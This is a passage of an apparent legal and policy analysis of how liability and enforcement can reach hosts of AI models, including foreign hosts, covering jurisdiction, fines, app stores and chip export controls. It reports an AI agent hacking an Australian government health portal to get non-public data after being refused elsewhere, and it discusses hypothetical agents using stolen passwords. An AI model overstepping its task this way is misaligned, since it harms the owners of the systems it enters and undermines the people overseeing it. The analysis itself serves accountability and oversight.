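The last column gives some reason to expect less overreaction from AI hosts. Suppose a harmful session would cost a host $2,400 in expected damages, as in the earlier monitoring example. If blocking a harmless session cost only $2 in lost fees, the host would block any session with more than a one in 1,200 chance of being harmful. But if a wrongful block drove away a customer worth $1,000, the host would block only when the chance was above about 29%. Hosts would therefore probably be much slower to block large business customers than anonymous users with small accounts.

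A host also produces the harmful conduct itself. A bank can report or refuse a payment but can't make its customers more honest, whereas the host of Kimi can switch to a better aligned model, fine-tune the one it has or limit the tools it offers. The medical evidence is therefore more relevant than the banking evidence to whether liability would make models safer, and it suggests a modest improvement along with some wasted precautions.

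A host can also see more than a bank can. Takáts's result depends on the bank being unable to tell the government how suspicious it finds a transaction, so a weak report looks the same as a strong one. A host could attach the commands the model ran and the sentence in which it decided to use a stolen password, so an investigator could quickly set aside the weak cases. That advantage would shrink if newer models put less of their planning into words, as OpenAI found with Astra.

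However, a host has no settled list of what to look for. Content ID has a reference file for each song, but hosts have no equivalent for an unauthorised login, which can look just like a permitted security test. Hosts would therefore probably make more errors than copyright filters do. A vague duty backed by large penalties would also give them a reason to turn away security testers first.

Moving would also be easier than it was for the sites that left the United States after FOSTA, which had to win back their advertisers and users. Several companies host Kimi, so a customer blocked by one can often switch to another by changing a web address and an access key in its software.

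## Suing a foreign host and collecting the judgment

When a customer switches to a host abroad, anyone harmed by the customer's agent has to sue a foreign company to hold the host liable. Suppose the retailer had chosen a cheaper host in China to run Kimi, and the hacked supplier was in Ohio. The supplier's claim would be no weaker than against an American host, but the supplier would have to show that an American court has power over a Chinese company, deliver the legal papers to that company, and find assets that some court will let the supplier take.

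The supplier would normally sue the retailer first, since it is closer and easier to find. The supplier has reason to sue the host when the retailer can't pay or when only the host was careless.

### Finding the host and a court

The retailer's machines carried out the agent's commands, so the supplier's server log shows only the retailer's internet address, and the supplier has to learn from the retailer which host it used. An American court can order the retailer to answer. If the retailer bought access through a reseller that spreads requests among several hosts, only the reseller may know which of them produced the command. If the customer was a criminal using a false name, the supplier may be unable to trace the command any further.

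The court also needs jurisdiction, the power to bind the host. The US Constitution generally requires the host itself to have had dealings with the state where the supplier sues. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Supreme Court held that injuring someone who has ties to a state isn't enough. In *J. McIntyre v. Nicastro* (2011), a British manufacturer could not be sued in New Jersey, though its machine had injured a worker there, because it had sold through an American distributor and hadn't aimed its sales at that state. A Chinese host that seeks out American businesses and bills them in dollars is easier to sue than one that accepts anyone who signs up, but the supplier would still have to connect the host to Ohio. For claims under federal law, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a court can sometimes count the host's dealings with the whole country, but negligence, the supplier's best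 claim, is a matter of state law.

A supplier in Germany would probably have less trouble, because German courts can hear a claim against a foreign company if the harm happened in Germany.

Choice of law is less of an obstacle. EU courts usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, even if that country or the defendant is outside the EU. Most American states apply the law of the place with the closest connection to the case, which is often where the injury happened. The host might argue that Chinese law should decide whether it was careless, because it made its monitoring decisions in China, but the supplier has a good chance of having the case decided under the law it knows.

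### Serving the papers and getting the logs

A claimant has to notify the defendant formally before a court can rule. The Hague Service Convention of 1965, which binds China, the United States and every EU country, sets out how to do this abroad. China does not accept service by post, so the claimant must send translated papers to the Chinese justice ministry, which arranges for a local court to deliver them. That can take a year or more, and China can refuse if it thinks delivery would harm its sovereignty or security.

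If six months pass without proof of delivery, an American court can give judgment anyway, as long as the supplier has made every reasonable effort to obtain that proof. But Chinese courts refuse to enforce a foreign judgment if the defendant never received a proper summons. If the supplier saves time this way in Ohio, it could be unable to enforce the judgment in China.

The host's logs may be even harder to get. The Supreme Court ruled in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that American courts can order foreign parties to hand over documents under ordinary American rules. But China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to get official approval before giving foreign courts data stored in China. The supplier could ask through a separate treaty, the Hague Evidence Convention. However, China accepts requests for documents before trial only if they list specific documents closely connected to the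 case, which a victim who has never seen the logs will struggle to do.

An American court can penalise a host for withholding its logs, much as it can for destroying them. Such penalties make it easier for a plaintiff to win the case, but they don't help it collect the judgment. The supplier could also rely on the retailer's records, which include the agent's commands but not necessarily its chain of thought.

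These problems are smaller when the victim is European and the host is American. A federal statute lets American courts order companies to provide evidence for lawsuits abroad, and most U.S. states enforce foreign damages awards if the foreign court had jurisdiction and followed a fair procedure.

### Getting the judgment recognised

An Ohio judgment has no force in China until a Chinese court recognises it. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental body, wrote the *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019) to make recognition more predictable. Under this treaty, courts in member countries must enforce one another's judgments without rehearing the case, subject to a list of exceptions.

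The treaty binds the EU and all its member states except Denmark. It also binds the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra. HCCH lists 33 parties because it counts the EU and its members separately. As of September 2026, the entry *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, showed that the United States and Russia had signed but not ratified the treaty and that China had not signed it.

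The treaty would do little for the supplier even if both countries joined. Its main rule for non-contractual claims covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and only if the act that directly caused the harm happened in the country where the court sits. The supplier lost data and money, and the host's machines issued the commands from China.

A judgment can also qualify if the host was based in the court's country, had a branch there, consented to the case, or argued the merits without contesting jurisdiction. So a foreign host with no branch in the United States would be safer ignoring the lawsuit. Under their own similar rules, courts in England, Singapore and Hong Kong generally enforce an American judgment only if the defendant was present in the United States or took part in the case. The supplier therefore probably couldn't use an Ohio default judgment to reach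 the host's bank account in Hong Kong.

Chinese courts can recognise foreign judgments without a treaty if the other country would do the same for theirs. In 2017, a court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment over a sale of shares, and China's highest court has since encouraged courts to read this rule more generously. A Chinese court would still check that Ohio had a proper connection to the dispute, and it can refuse a judgment that harms China's public interest. An award against a Chinese AI company for failing to monitor its model might be more sensitive than one over shares.

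The supplier may do better to sue in China from the start. It would avoid the recognition problem, and a Chinese court could order the host to produce its logs. The supplier would probably have to prove fault, though, as in the Hangzhou chatbot case.

If the retailer's contract with the host provides for arbitration, the retailer could seek to enforce an award under the New York Convention of 1958, which covers more than 170 countries, including China. The supplier cannot do this because it has no contract with the host and therefore no agreement to arbitrate. The supplier might therefore do better to sue the retailer, and leave the retailer to recover the money from the host, than to sue the host directly.

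### A small host in a country with weak courts

Suppose the host is a three-person company registered in a country where an ordinary debt case takes many years. It downloaded Kimi for free, rents its chips in another country, and takes payment in cryptocurrency.

The supplier may not be able to find anyone to sue. The company's registered address could be a mailbox, and its customers may know it only by its website. The Service Convention does not apply when the defendant's address is unknown, so an American judge might allow service by email. If the judge also accepts jurisdiction, the supplier can easily win by default because nobody appears for the company.

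Collecting the judgment is close to hopeless, because the company owns no chips or buildings and its founders can move its money before a local court acts. They can then close the company, open another under a new name and download the weights again. A local lawyer would want payment in advance to pursue a debtor like this, and the supplier would have little reason to agree.

By contrast, a large Chinese host has property and a reputation. It may also have customers in the United States who owe it money, and an American court can order some of them to pay the supplier instead.

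### How the chances multiply

As with a domestic host, the chance that a foreign host pays is the product of the chances of success at each step. The table uses invented figures and assumes that the victim already knows which host to sue. Each percentage is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have.

| Host | Jurisdiction | Judgment | Collection | Host pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American host | 100% | 50% | 90% | 45% |
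| Large host in China | 80% | 50% | 20% | 8% |
| Small host in a country with weak courts | 60% | 90% | 5% | 2.7% |

In the earlier example, monitoring became worthwhile when a host had a one-third chance of paying damages. Only the American host's chance is higher than that. The Chinese host would spend $2 million a month on monitoring to save an expected $480,000 in damages (8% of $6 million). If victims discover only 70% of AI intrusions, and trace 70% of those to the right host, the Chinese host's chance of paying falls to about 4%.

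Better rules on jurisdiction would not change the Chinese host's decision. If jurisdiction were certain, the host would still pay in only 10% of cases. If winning were certain too, it would pay in 20%. With the original chances of jurisdiction and of winning, collection would have to succeed more than 83% of the time to change the decision.

Courts could instead raise the damages to make up for the victims who never collect. At 8%, an award would have to be more than four times the harm. But the extra money would be hardest to collect from the hosts it was meant for, because the 2019 convention lets courts refuse to enforce any part of an award that exceeds the actual loss, and Chinese courts can also refuse to enforce punitive damages.

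The chances also depend on the size of the claim, because a victim won't sue if the case costs more than it can expect to recover. With an 8% chance of collecting, the supplier's $200,000 claim is worth $16,000. If a cross-border lawsuit costs $100,000, only victims who have lost more than $1.25 million will sue at those odds. A foreign host whose agents cause many small losses might therefore never face a lawsuit.

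### Why fines are harder to collect than damages

A government could fine a foreign host instead of waiting for victims to sue. Fines avoid the problem of individual claims too small to justify a lawsuit, but they are harder to enforce abroad because courts traditionally refuse to carry out another country's punishments. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court said that whether a law counts as a punishment for this purpose depends on whether it punishes an offence against the public or compensates a private person.

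Treaties and statutes make the same distinction. The 2019 convention excludes administrative matters and privacy cases. Even Bermuda, a British territory, has a 1958 statute that enforces British judgments for money but not for taxes, fines or other penalties, according to The Legal 500's *Bermuda* (2026). The fine on hosts that don't monitor, which would fix the incentive problem for a domestic host, would therefore work badly against a foreign one. Compensation would be easier to collect, but only up to the value of the defendant's assets.

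Regulators can also wait years for money from companies with large local offices. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable. Distance therefore only partly explains unpaid fines. Still, Ireland can eventually seize a company's local assets, which a regulator can't do when the company is absent.

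### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, shows how long a firm can resist paying foreign fines. It collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them, mainly to police forces. France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it almost €100 million in total for breaking EU privacy law, including a Dutch fine of €30.5 million.

Clearview has paid none of it, according to TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI*. Fortune (2024) reports that when France fined the company in 2022, its chief executive said it had no clients or premises there and that EU privacy law didn't apply to it. Clearview also didn't challenge the EU decisions in court. The privacy group noyb says European authorities have found no way to enforce their fines and bans.

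Clearview did contest its penalty in Britain, where the Information Commissioner fined it about £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner lacked jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from October 19 to 21, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). No judgment had been reported by early December, more than four years after the fine.

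Clearview argues that British law applies only to companies that monitor people's behaviour themselves, and that its customers do the monitoring, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. The Commissioner answers that collecting and organising the photographs is already monitoring. A foreign host could similarly argue that its customer carried out the harmful act. The argument resembles the one in *Amazon v. Perplexity* over who "accessed" Amazon's computers.

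In June 2024, Clearview settled private lawsuits in Illinois over the same database. TRT World's *Dutch watchdog levies fine on Clearview over 'illegal database' of faces* cites lawyers' estimate that the deal could be worth more than $50 million. People who could sue Clearview in its home country got a settlement, while European regulators with larger claims got nothing. Location isn't the only difference, though, because Illinois has an unusually strong law on facial data.

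### Ofcom and 4chan

Britain's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, fine companies anywhere in the world if people in the UK use their websites. In August 2025, Ofcom threatened to fine 4chan, an American forum, £20,000 for ignoring requests for information. 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington later that month, claiming that Ofcom was violating their constitutional rights. Ofcom imposed the fine in October.

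In March 2026, Ofcom fined 4chan a further £520,000, of which £450,000 was for having no age checks to keep children away from pornography. Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* set out daily penalties of up to £800 in total if the forum didn't comply by April 2. City AM's *4Chan ridicules Ofcom after UK regulator issues £500K fine* reports that 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a giant hamster. Ofcom asked for the money again in July, and Byrne replied with another hamster picture.

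The American judge dismissed 4chan's lawsuit on September 15. According to *US court dismisses 4chan's case against Britain's media regulator* (The Straits Times), he said the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". But he also indicated that those courts might protect the forums if Ofcom tried to enforce a penalty there. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes him as saying that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution and don't have to enforce foreign penalties. Byrne, who is 4chan's advocate, considers the matter over for practical purposes. The judge's remarks don't bind a later court, but Ofcom would have to overcome both objections to enforce a penalty in America.

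A damages award against a host would be easier to defend in an American court because the supplier would be seeking compensation rather than a penalty. Compensation for a corrupted database also has little to do with free speech.

Ofcom's wider record is mixed. Its chief executive told Parliament on October 20 that companies had paid only two of eleven fines, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). She said four of the sites had blocked UK visitors and three were still running unchanged. The total of eleven probably groups some penalties together, since Ofcom had already counted 16 fines against six companies in March.

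Many sites have nevertheless changed their behaviour. Ofcom said in March that almost 80 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in the UK had age checks. Ofcom (2026) announced in September that it had fined the owner of another site £730,000 and that the site had introduced checks. Byrne says that Ofcom has targeted about 200 American platforms and that only four, all his clients, refused. A company that wants British customers may obey Ofcom even if Ofcom could never collect a fine from it.

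An AI host with many American or European customers might respond in the same way. But leaving the market is a worse solution for AI agents than for websites. A forum that blocks British visitors no longer shows them its pages, but if a Chinese host blocks American customers, its agent can still break into a server in Ohio while working for someone in Brazil.

### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

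An intrusion into an Australian government website tested what happens when the victim is a friendly state and the host is a large American company. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. In Australian time, they were:

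- On June 19, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent hacked into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
- By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion, which it found while reviewing billions of test and training runs.
- On September 10, OpenAI emailed a public inbox meant for tips about security flaws. Staff didn't see the message until the next afternoon.
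- On September 15, the agency that runs Medicare confirmed the flaw. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on about September 19.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the intrusion to June 18 and its discovery to August 11, a discrepancy probably due to the time difference. By either set of dates, Australia waited about 12 weeks, including a month after OpenAI knew about the intrusion.

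Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public on September 24 and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and apologised on September 29.

Several steps that would stop the supplier were easy here. OpenAI identified itself, admitted what its agent had done and has plenty of money. American courts would probably enforce an Australian award of damages. The difficulty was detecting the intrusion, which Australia's own systems had missed. If OpenAI had kept no logs, or had said nothing, the government might never have known there was anyone to sue.

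Any damages would also be small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". A court would award the cost of investigating and repairing the portal, which might be too little to influence a company of OpenAI's size. A fine could be larger but would be harder to enforce in the United States.

TechRadar reports that Albanese warned of legal consequences, but no lawsuit or prosecution had been reported by December 1. By then, Australia had set up a taskforce, begun a forensic investigation and ordered a rapid review by government agencies, and it was planning an AI safety law for 2027. An Australian official quoted by The Indian Express said that liability "has to be traced back to the intent" of whoever created or directed the agent. That approach would make a case difficult, because nobody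 at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in.

Diplomatic concerns may also have made Australia cautious. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that Washington had already criticised Australia over its ban on social media for children under 16. A government that sues a leading American company has to consider how the United States will react, but a private claimant usually does not.

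### Criminal cases and countries that shield their firms

Prosecutors can ask another government to collect evidence under a mutual legal assistance treaty, or to extradite a suspect. Extradition applies to people, not companies, and the conduct usually has to be a crime in both countries. Few countries would recognise an offence that made a host's managers guilty of whatever their model did, so such a law would be hard to enforce abroad.

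The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and China doesn't extradite its own citizens. The two countries have had a mutual legal assistance agreement since 2001, but each can refuse requests that affect its sovereignty or security. A 2018 Chinese law also bars companies in China from giving evidence to foreign prosecutors without official approval. In 2014, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial. A prosecution over an AI agent that acted by itself would be even harder, because those officers allegedly meant to break in.

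Criminal charges can still make travel risky. After Clearview had left fines unpaid for years, noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria in October 2025. noyb pointed out that the managers could face prison, particularly if they travelled to Europe. Prosecutors don't have to bring charges, but an executive may worry more about being arrested at an airport than about a fine the company can ignore. The founders of the small host could avoid countries likely to arrest them.

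Eight countries and the EU have also signed a new treaty meant to make it easier to confiscate criminal assets abroad (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty could help when a host deliberately runs models for criminals, but an ordinary failure to monitor is not a crime in most countries.

Two bills before Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove foreign regulators' immunity in American courts, so that American companies could sue the regulators over what the sponsors consider censorship. The bills are a response to rules on speech, but depending on the final wording, an American host might also try to use them against a European regulator that fined it over a model's output. Like the liability bills, they will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them.

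## Reaching foreign hosts through firms at home

A government that can't collect from a foreign host can often pressure a firm nearer home that the host relies on, such as a local representative, an app store, an internet provider, a payment company or the owner of the chips it rents. These firms have assets that a local court can seize. But they see much less of the model's behavior than the host does, and a determined host can manage without some of them.

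### Finding a local firm to sue

EU product law already works this way for imported goods. Suppose a woman in Lyon subscribes to an AI assistant that a Singapore company developed and hosts, and a defect in it destroys ten years of her family photographs. The Singapore company is liable as the manufacturer. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, also gives her other possible defendants:

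- The importer, which is whoever puts a product from outside the EU on the EU market.
- The manufacturer's authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that has a written mandate to carry out certain tasks for it.
- A fulfilment service provider, if there is no importer or representative in the EU. This is a firm that does at least two of four jobs: storing, packaging, addressing and dispatching goods it doesn't own.
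- A distributor, if she can't identify any of these firms in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own distributor, within a month of her asking.
- An online marketplace, on the same terms as a distributor, but only if it led the average consumer to think that it was supplying the product itself or controlled the trader.

According to EUbusiness, the aim is that a victim always has a firm within the EU to claim from. That is realistic for a washing machine, because someone has to bring it into the EU and deliver it. But the assistant reaches Lyon over the internet, and nobody stores or posts it, so there is no fulfilment provider. The definition of an importer doesn't require the importer to be in the EU, so the Singapore company might count as its own importer, which would still leave her without a firm in the EU to claim from.

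She would have a local defendant if she had bought the assistant through a French reseller. The reseller couldn't escape liability by naming the Singapore company, because that company is outside the EU. The reseller therefore has good reason to ask how the host monitors its models. It also has leverage that a victim lacks, because it pays the host every month and can negotiate a right to withhold part of the payment.

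The directive lets member states use special schemes to compensate victims who can find nobody to pay them. The European Union made fulfilment providers liable partly because regulators had found supply chains that the older categories didn't fit. It could add a category for online services in the same way. But the remaining candidates, such as payment companies and internet providers, know little about the models their customers use.

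The AI Act does more to give regulators a local contact than to give victims a local source of compensation. Only foreign providers of high-risk AI systems and of general-purpose models have to appoint an authorised representative under the Act (Friedl, 2025). The authorities must be able to deal with a general-purpose model provider's representative in addition to the provider or instead of it, and to get documents from the representative (Steptoe, *Obligations for Authorized Representatives of General-Purpose AI models*, 2024). The representative can't read the model's commands or block them. If it thinks the provider is breaking the Act, it has to resign and tell the regulator.

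A firm that acts as an AI company's representative might still have to pay under the Product Liability Directive, so it has a reason to check the company before taking the job and to charge for the risk.

Neither kind of representative would help much against a Chinese host of Kimi. The host wouldn't have to appoint either one, because Moonshot developed the model and is therefore its provider, and a retailer's purchasing agent isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses. Moonshot might not need a representative either, since the Act exempts providers of free and open-source models unless the model poses a systemic risk. If a company ignores the duty to appoint a representative, the regulator still has to fine a firm it can't reach.

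### Threatening a host's access to customers

Governments have more leverage over a host that wants to keep selling in their market. For the large Chinese host in the earlier example, monitoring costs $1.52 million a month more than it saves in damages. The host would monitor if it were otherwise certain to lose a market where its monthly profit exceeded that amount. If the chance of losing the market were 50%, its monthly profit there would have to exceed about $3 million. A small host with few customers in the country would have little to lose.

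Britain has some of the broadest powers to reach foreign hosts through other firms. In the most serious cases, its regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with a service, or internet providers to block it (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The court can make the order only if it is proportionate and prevents significant harm to people in the UK.

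These powers come from the Online Safety Act, which doesn't cover every AI host. According to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026), a chatbot falls outside the Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't produce pornography. A host that sells Kimi to businesses through a programming interface could easily fall outside the Act. Ofcom would then have no power to block the host, even if an AI agent it hosted had broken into a British company's server.

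The methods also differ in what they stop. An internet provider that blocks a host's website stops casual users, but others can connect through another country. Removing an app from a store stops new downloads but usually leaves existing copies working. Neither method does much to stop business customers, who may never use the app or the website and can buy access through a foreign reseller.

Payment companies can hurt a host more because they are hard to replace. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after a newspaper reported on videos of child abuse there. Within days, the site removed millions of videos that unverified users had uploaded. No court had ordered either step. A host that takes cryptocurrency can avoid this pressure, though most business customers would probably rather pay by card or invoice.

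A procurement ban puts the duty on public agencies, which must not buy or use the host's service. Australia, for example, banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices in February 2025. Such a ban protects government data, but a host with few government customers loses little. Contractors' staff may also unknowingly use the same model through another firm's software.

All these measures work better as threats than as protection. Once a government has blocked a host, it has no leverage left over the company, and the host's agents can still reach servers in that country.

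### DeepSeek in Italy

On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored it. By the next day, the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. On January 30, the Garante ordered the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The companies had told the Garante that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them.

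DeepSeek's app left the stores after a regulator asked questions but before the regulator issued any order. Its removal didn't show that DeepSeek had changed how it handled data, and people who had already installed the app could reportedly keep using it.

A similar step was more effective in South Korea. DeepSeek suspended downloads there in February 2025 while the country's privacy regulator examined the app, and restored them in late April with a revised privacy policy. This may be because DeepSeek chose to cooperate in Korea but at first denied that Italian regulators had any power over it. It later became more cooperative in Italy too. Italy's competition authority opened a case in June 2025 over DeepSeek's weak warnings that its answers could be false, and closed it in January 2026 after the company promised clearer ones.

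DeepSeek's models remained available from other hosts throughout. Microsoft and AWS began offering DeepSeek's R1 model on their own platforms in the same week as the Garante's order. This was a reasonable outcome for a regulator worried about personal data going to China, because a model running on Microsoft's machines doesn't have to send data there. If the Garante had thought R1 itself was dangerous, action against the app would have left much of the problem unaddressed.

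### Grok and the sexualised images

In late 2025, users of X discovered that they could ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) describes a study by the research group AI Forensics of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. Over half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

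Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain itself. Storyboard18's *Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok over surge in non-consensual AI-generated sexual imagery* reports that in the same period, India ordered X to stop Grok from producing obscene content and the European Commission told X to keep all its documents about Grok. X first responded by limiting image generation to paying subscribers. According to The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*, the British government complained that this made unlawful images "a premium service", but said it also proved that X could act quickly when it wanted to.

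Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday, January 10, and Malaysia followed. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) describes them as the first countries to block it. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on Monday, January 12. By January 15, X had announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to undress them. The announcement came hours after California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI, according to Storyboard18's *X restricts Grok’s image edits after backlash over sexualised AI content*.

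Apple also put private pressure on X and Grok. After receiving complaints and seeing the news coverage, it contacted them and asked for a plan to improve moderation, according to 9to5Mac. MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) quotes a letter in which Apple told senators that X had largely fixed its own app but that Grok's still broke the rules. Apple rejected that version of Grok's app and warned that it could remove the app. It accepted a later version, as The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports. An app store can test a product before releasing it and can withdraw it in many countries at once, which no single regulator can do. But Apple decided in secret, under its own rules, and could have decided otherwise.

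Publicity came first in this case, and regulators' questions followed within days. Then came the paywall, the two national blocks, the formal investigations and finally, about ten days after Ofcom's first contact, the ban on undressing real people. No regulator had yet found that X or xAI had broken the law, so any influence from legal liability came from the prospect of it. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, which may have helped push X and xAI to act. So many kinds of pressure arrived in the same fortnight that nobody outside the company can say which mattered most.

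The quick fix was also incomplete. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) notes that Reuters found Grok still producing sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented. The same October report says new limits on the separate Grok app stop UK users from viewing, generating or sharing pornography with it. In its October update, Ofcom said it had finished gathering evidence and would now decide whether X had complied, but it had not issued even a provisional finding. The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December.

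The EU has banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. As the ban took effect in December, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were protecting users from such tools, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. The Commission was again looking to the companies through which people find a service, as well as to the service itself. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs more AI rules or needs to enforce the ones it has.

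The pressure on Grok depended on features that many hosts don't share. Grok had a famous owner, a large audience and an app in Apple's store, and anyone could type a request to test whether it had changed. But people outside the host can't easily test whether a purchasing agent will use a stolen password, so it would be much harder to hold a host to a promise to fix this.

### What the owner of the chips can do

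Every host needs chips, and many rent them. Heim and colleagues propose that hardware owners keep AI systems secure, record who uses large amounts of computing power, verify customers' identities and activities, and cut off customers who break the rules.

A hardware owner can do some of this without reading any customer data. It knows how many chips a tenant has rented, how long the tenant has used them and roughly how busy they were. It can then estimate the total computation:

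computation = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time

A tenant that runs 1,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and averaging 40% of that rate, performs about 10²⁴ operations. The pattern of use helps show what the chips were used for. Training typically keeps the same chips busy day and night for weeks and moves a lot of data between them, while the load from serving a model rises and falls with its users' activity over the day.

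None of this would reveal the break-in at the supplier, because it would appear only as a few lines of text among billions. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let tenants prove particular facts about their work without showing the owner their code and data. For example, a host might prove that it runs a certain monitor on every request, but not that its staff respond to the alerts.

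The tenant's identity is the most useful thing the owner can record for liability. The three-person company that hosts Kimi behind a mailbox address still has to rent its chips from someone. If the hardware owner had checked who was behind the account, a court could order it to tell the supplier who that was. A government could also order the owner to stop serving the company. The company could respond by using a front company or moving to a cloud in a country with no such rules. Heim and colleagues warn that their scheme will not stop this kind of move unless many countries adopt it.

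The United States has tried to require such identity checks since January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained very capable models. Commerce proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but didn't finalise them before Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and left his own in place. Commerce has since imposed different customer checks through its controls on chip exports.

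### Chip controls and remote access

American export controls stopped companies based in China from buying the most advanced chips, but did not clearly stop them from renting the same chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

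On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to close this gap. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another listed country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers access through intermediaries and chips already installed abroad, if their use changes. The article gives November 19 as the expected effective date. Data centres that already provide more than the set amount to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

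Under the rule, chip sellers are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre that buys from them checks its own clients. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS will presume the seller knew of a violation if the data centre won't provide enough information. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also takes into account any company in a restricted country for which the direct customer trains or provides models.

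The rule may not survive a legal challenge in full. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to say that selling computing power was a service outside its export rules, and BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority to regulate such sales. Congress hasn't passed the bill.

The rule is poorly targeted for making hosts behave responsibly because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters. A careful Chinese host could lose its chips while a careless Canadian one keeps them. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy* that interventions further up the supply chain are generally less precise. Commerce could in principle target this rule better by granting licences only to hosts that monitor their models, keep logs and appoint an American agent whom victims can sue. A host that ignored a judgment would then lose its access to chips, much as it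 would forfeit a bond.

The threshold also does not cover small hosts. It equals the maximum power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An open-weight model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on eight H200s, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, so 750 could hold about 90 copies. Each copy can answer many customers at once, so a host could run a sizeable business, and do a lot of damage, without reaching the threshold.

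Companies can also hide who is using the chips. Lau and colleagues report that on November 23 Commerce added seven Southeast Asian firms to its list of companies subject to special export restrictions, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. That would help catch smuggling, but a chip's location doesn't show who is renting it. Members of Congress are trying to add tighter limits to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on Chinese access to the most advanced chips, whether bought or rented.

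### Cooperation between governments

Most of these measures fail when the host moves to a country that doesn't apply them, so governments have reason to agree on common rules. The Financial Action Task Force is a precedent from banking. This intergovernmental body sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then check customers from those countries more closely. The new American chip rule takes a similar but rougher approach. The Vanguard USA reports that Commerce may respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports or listing companies.

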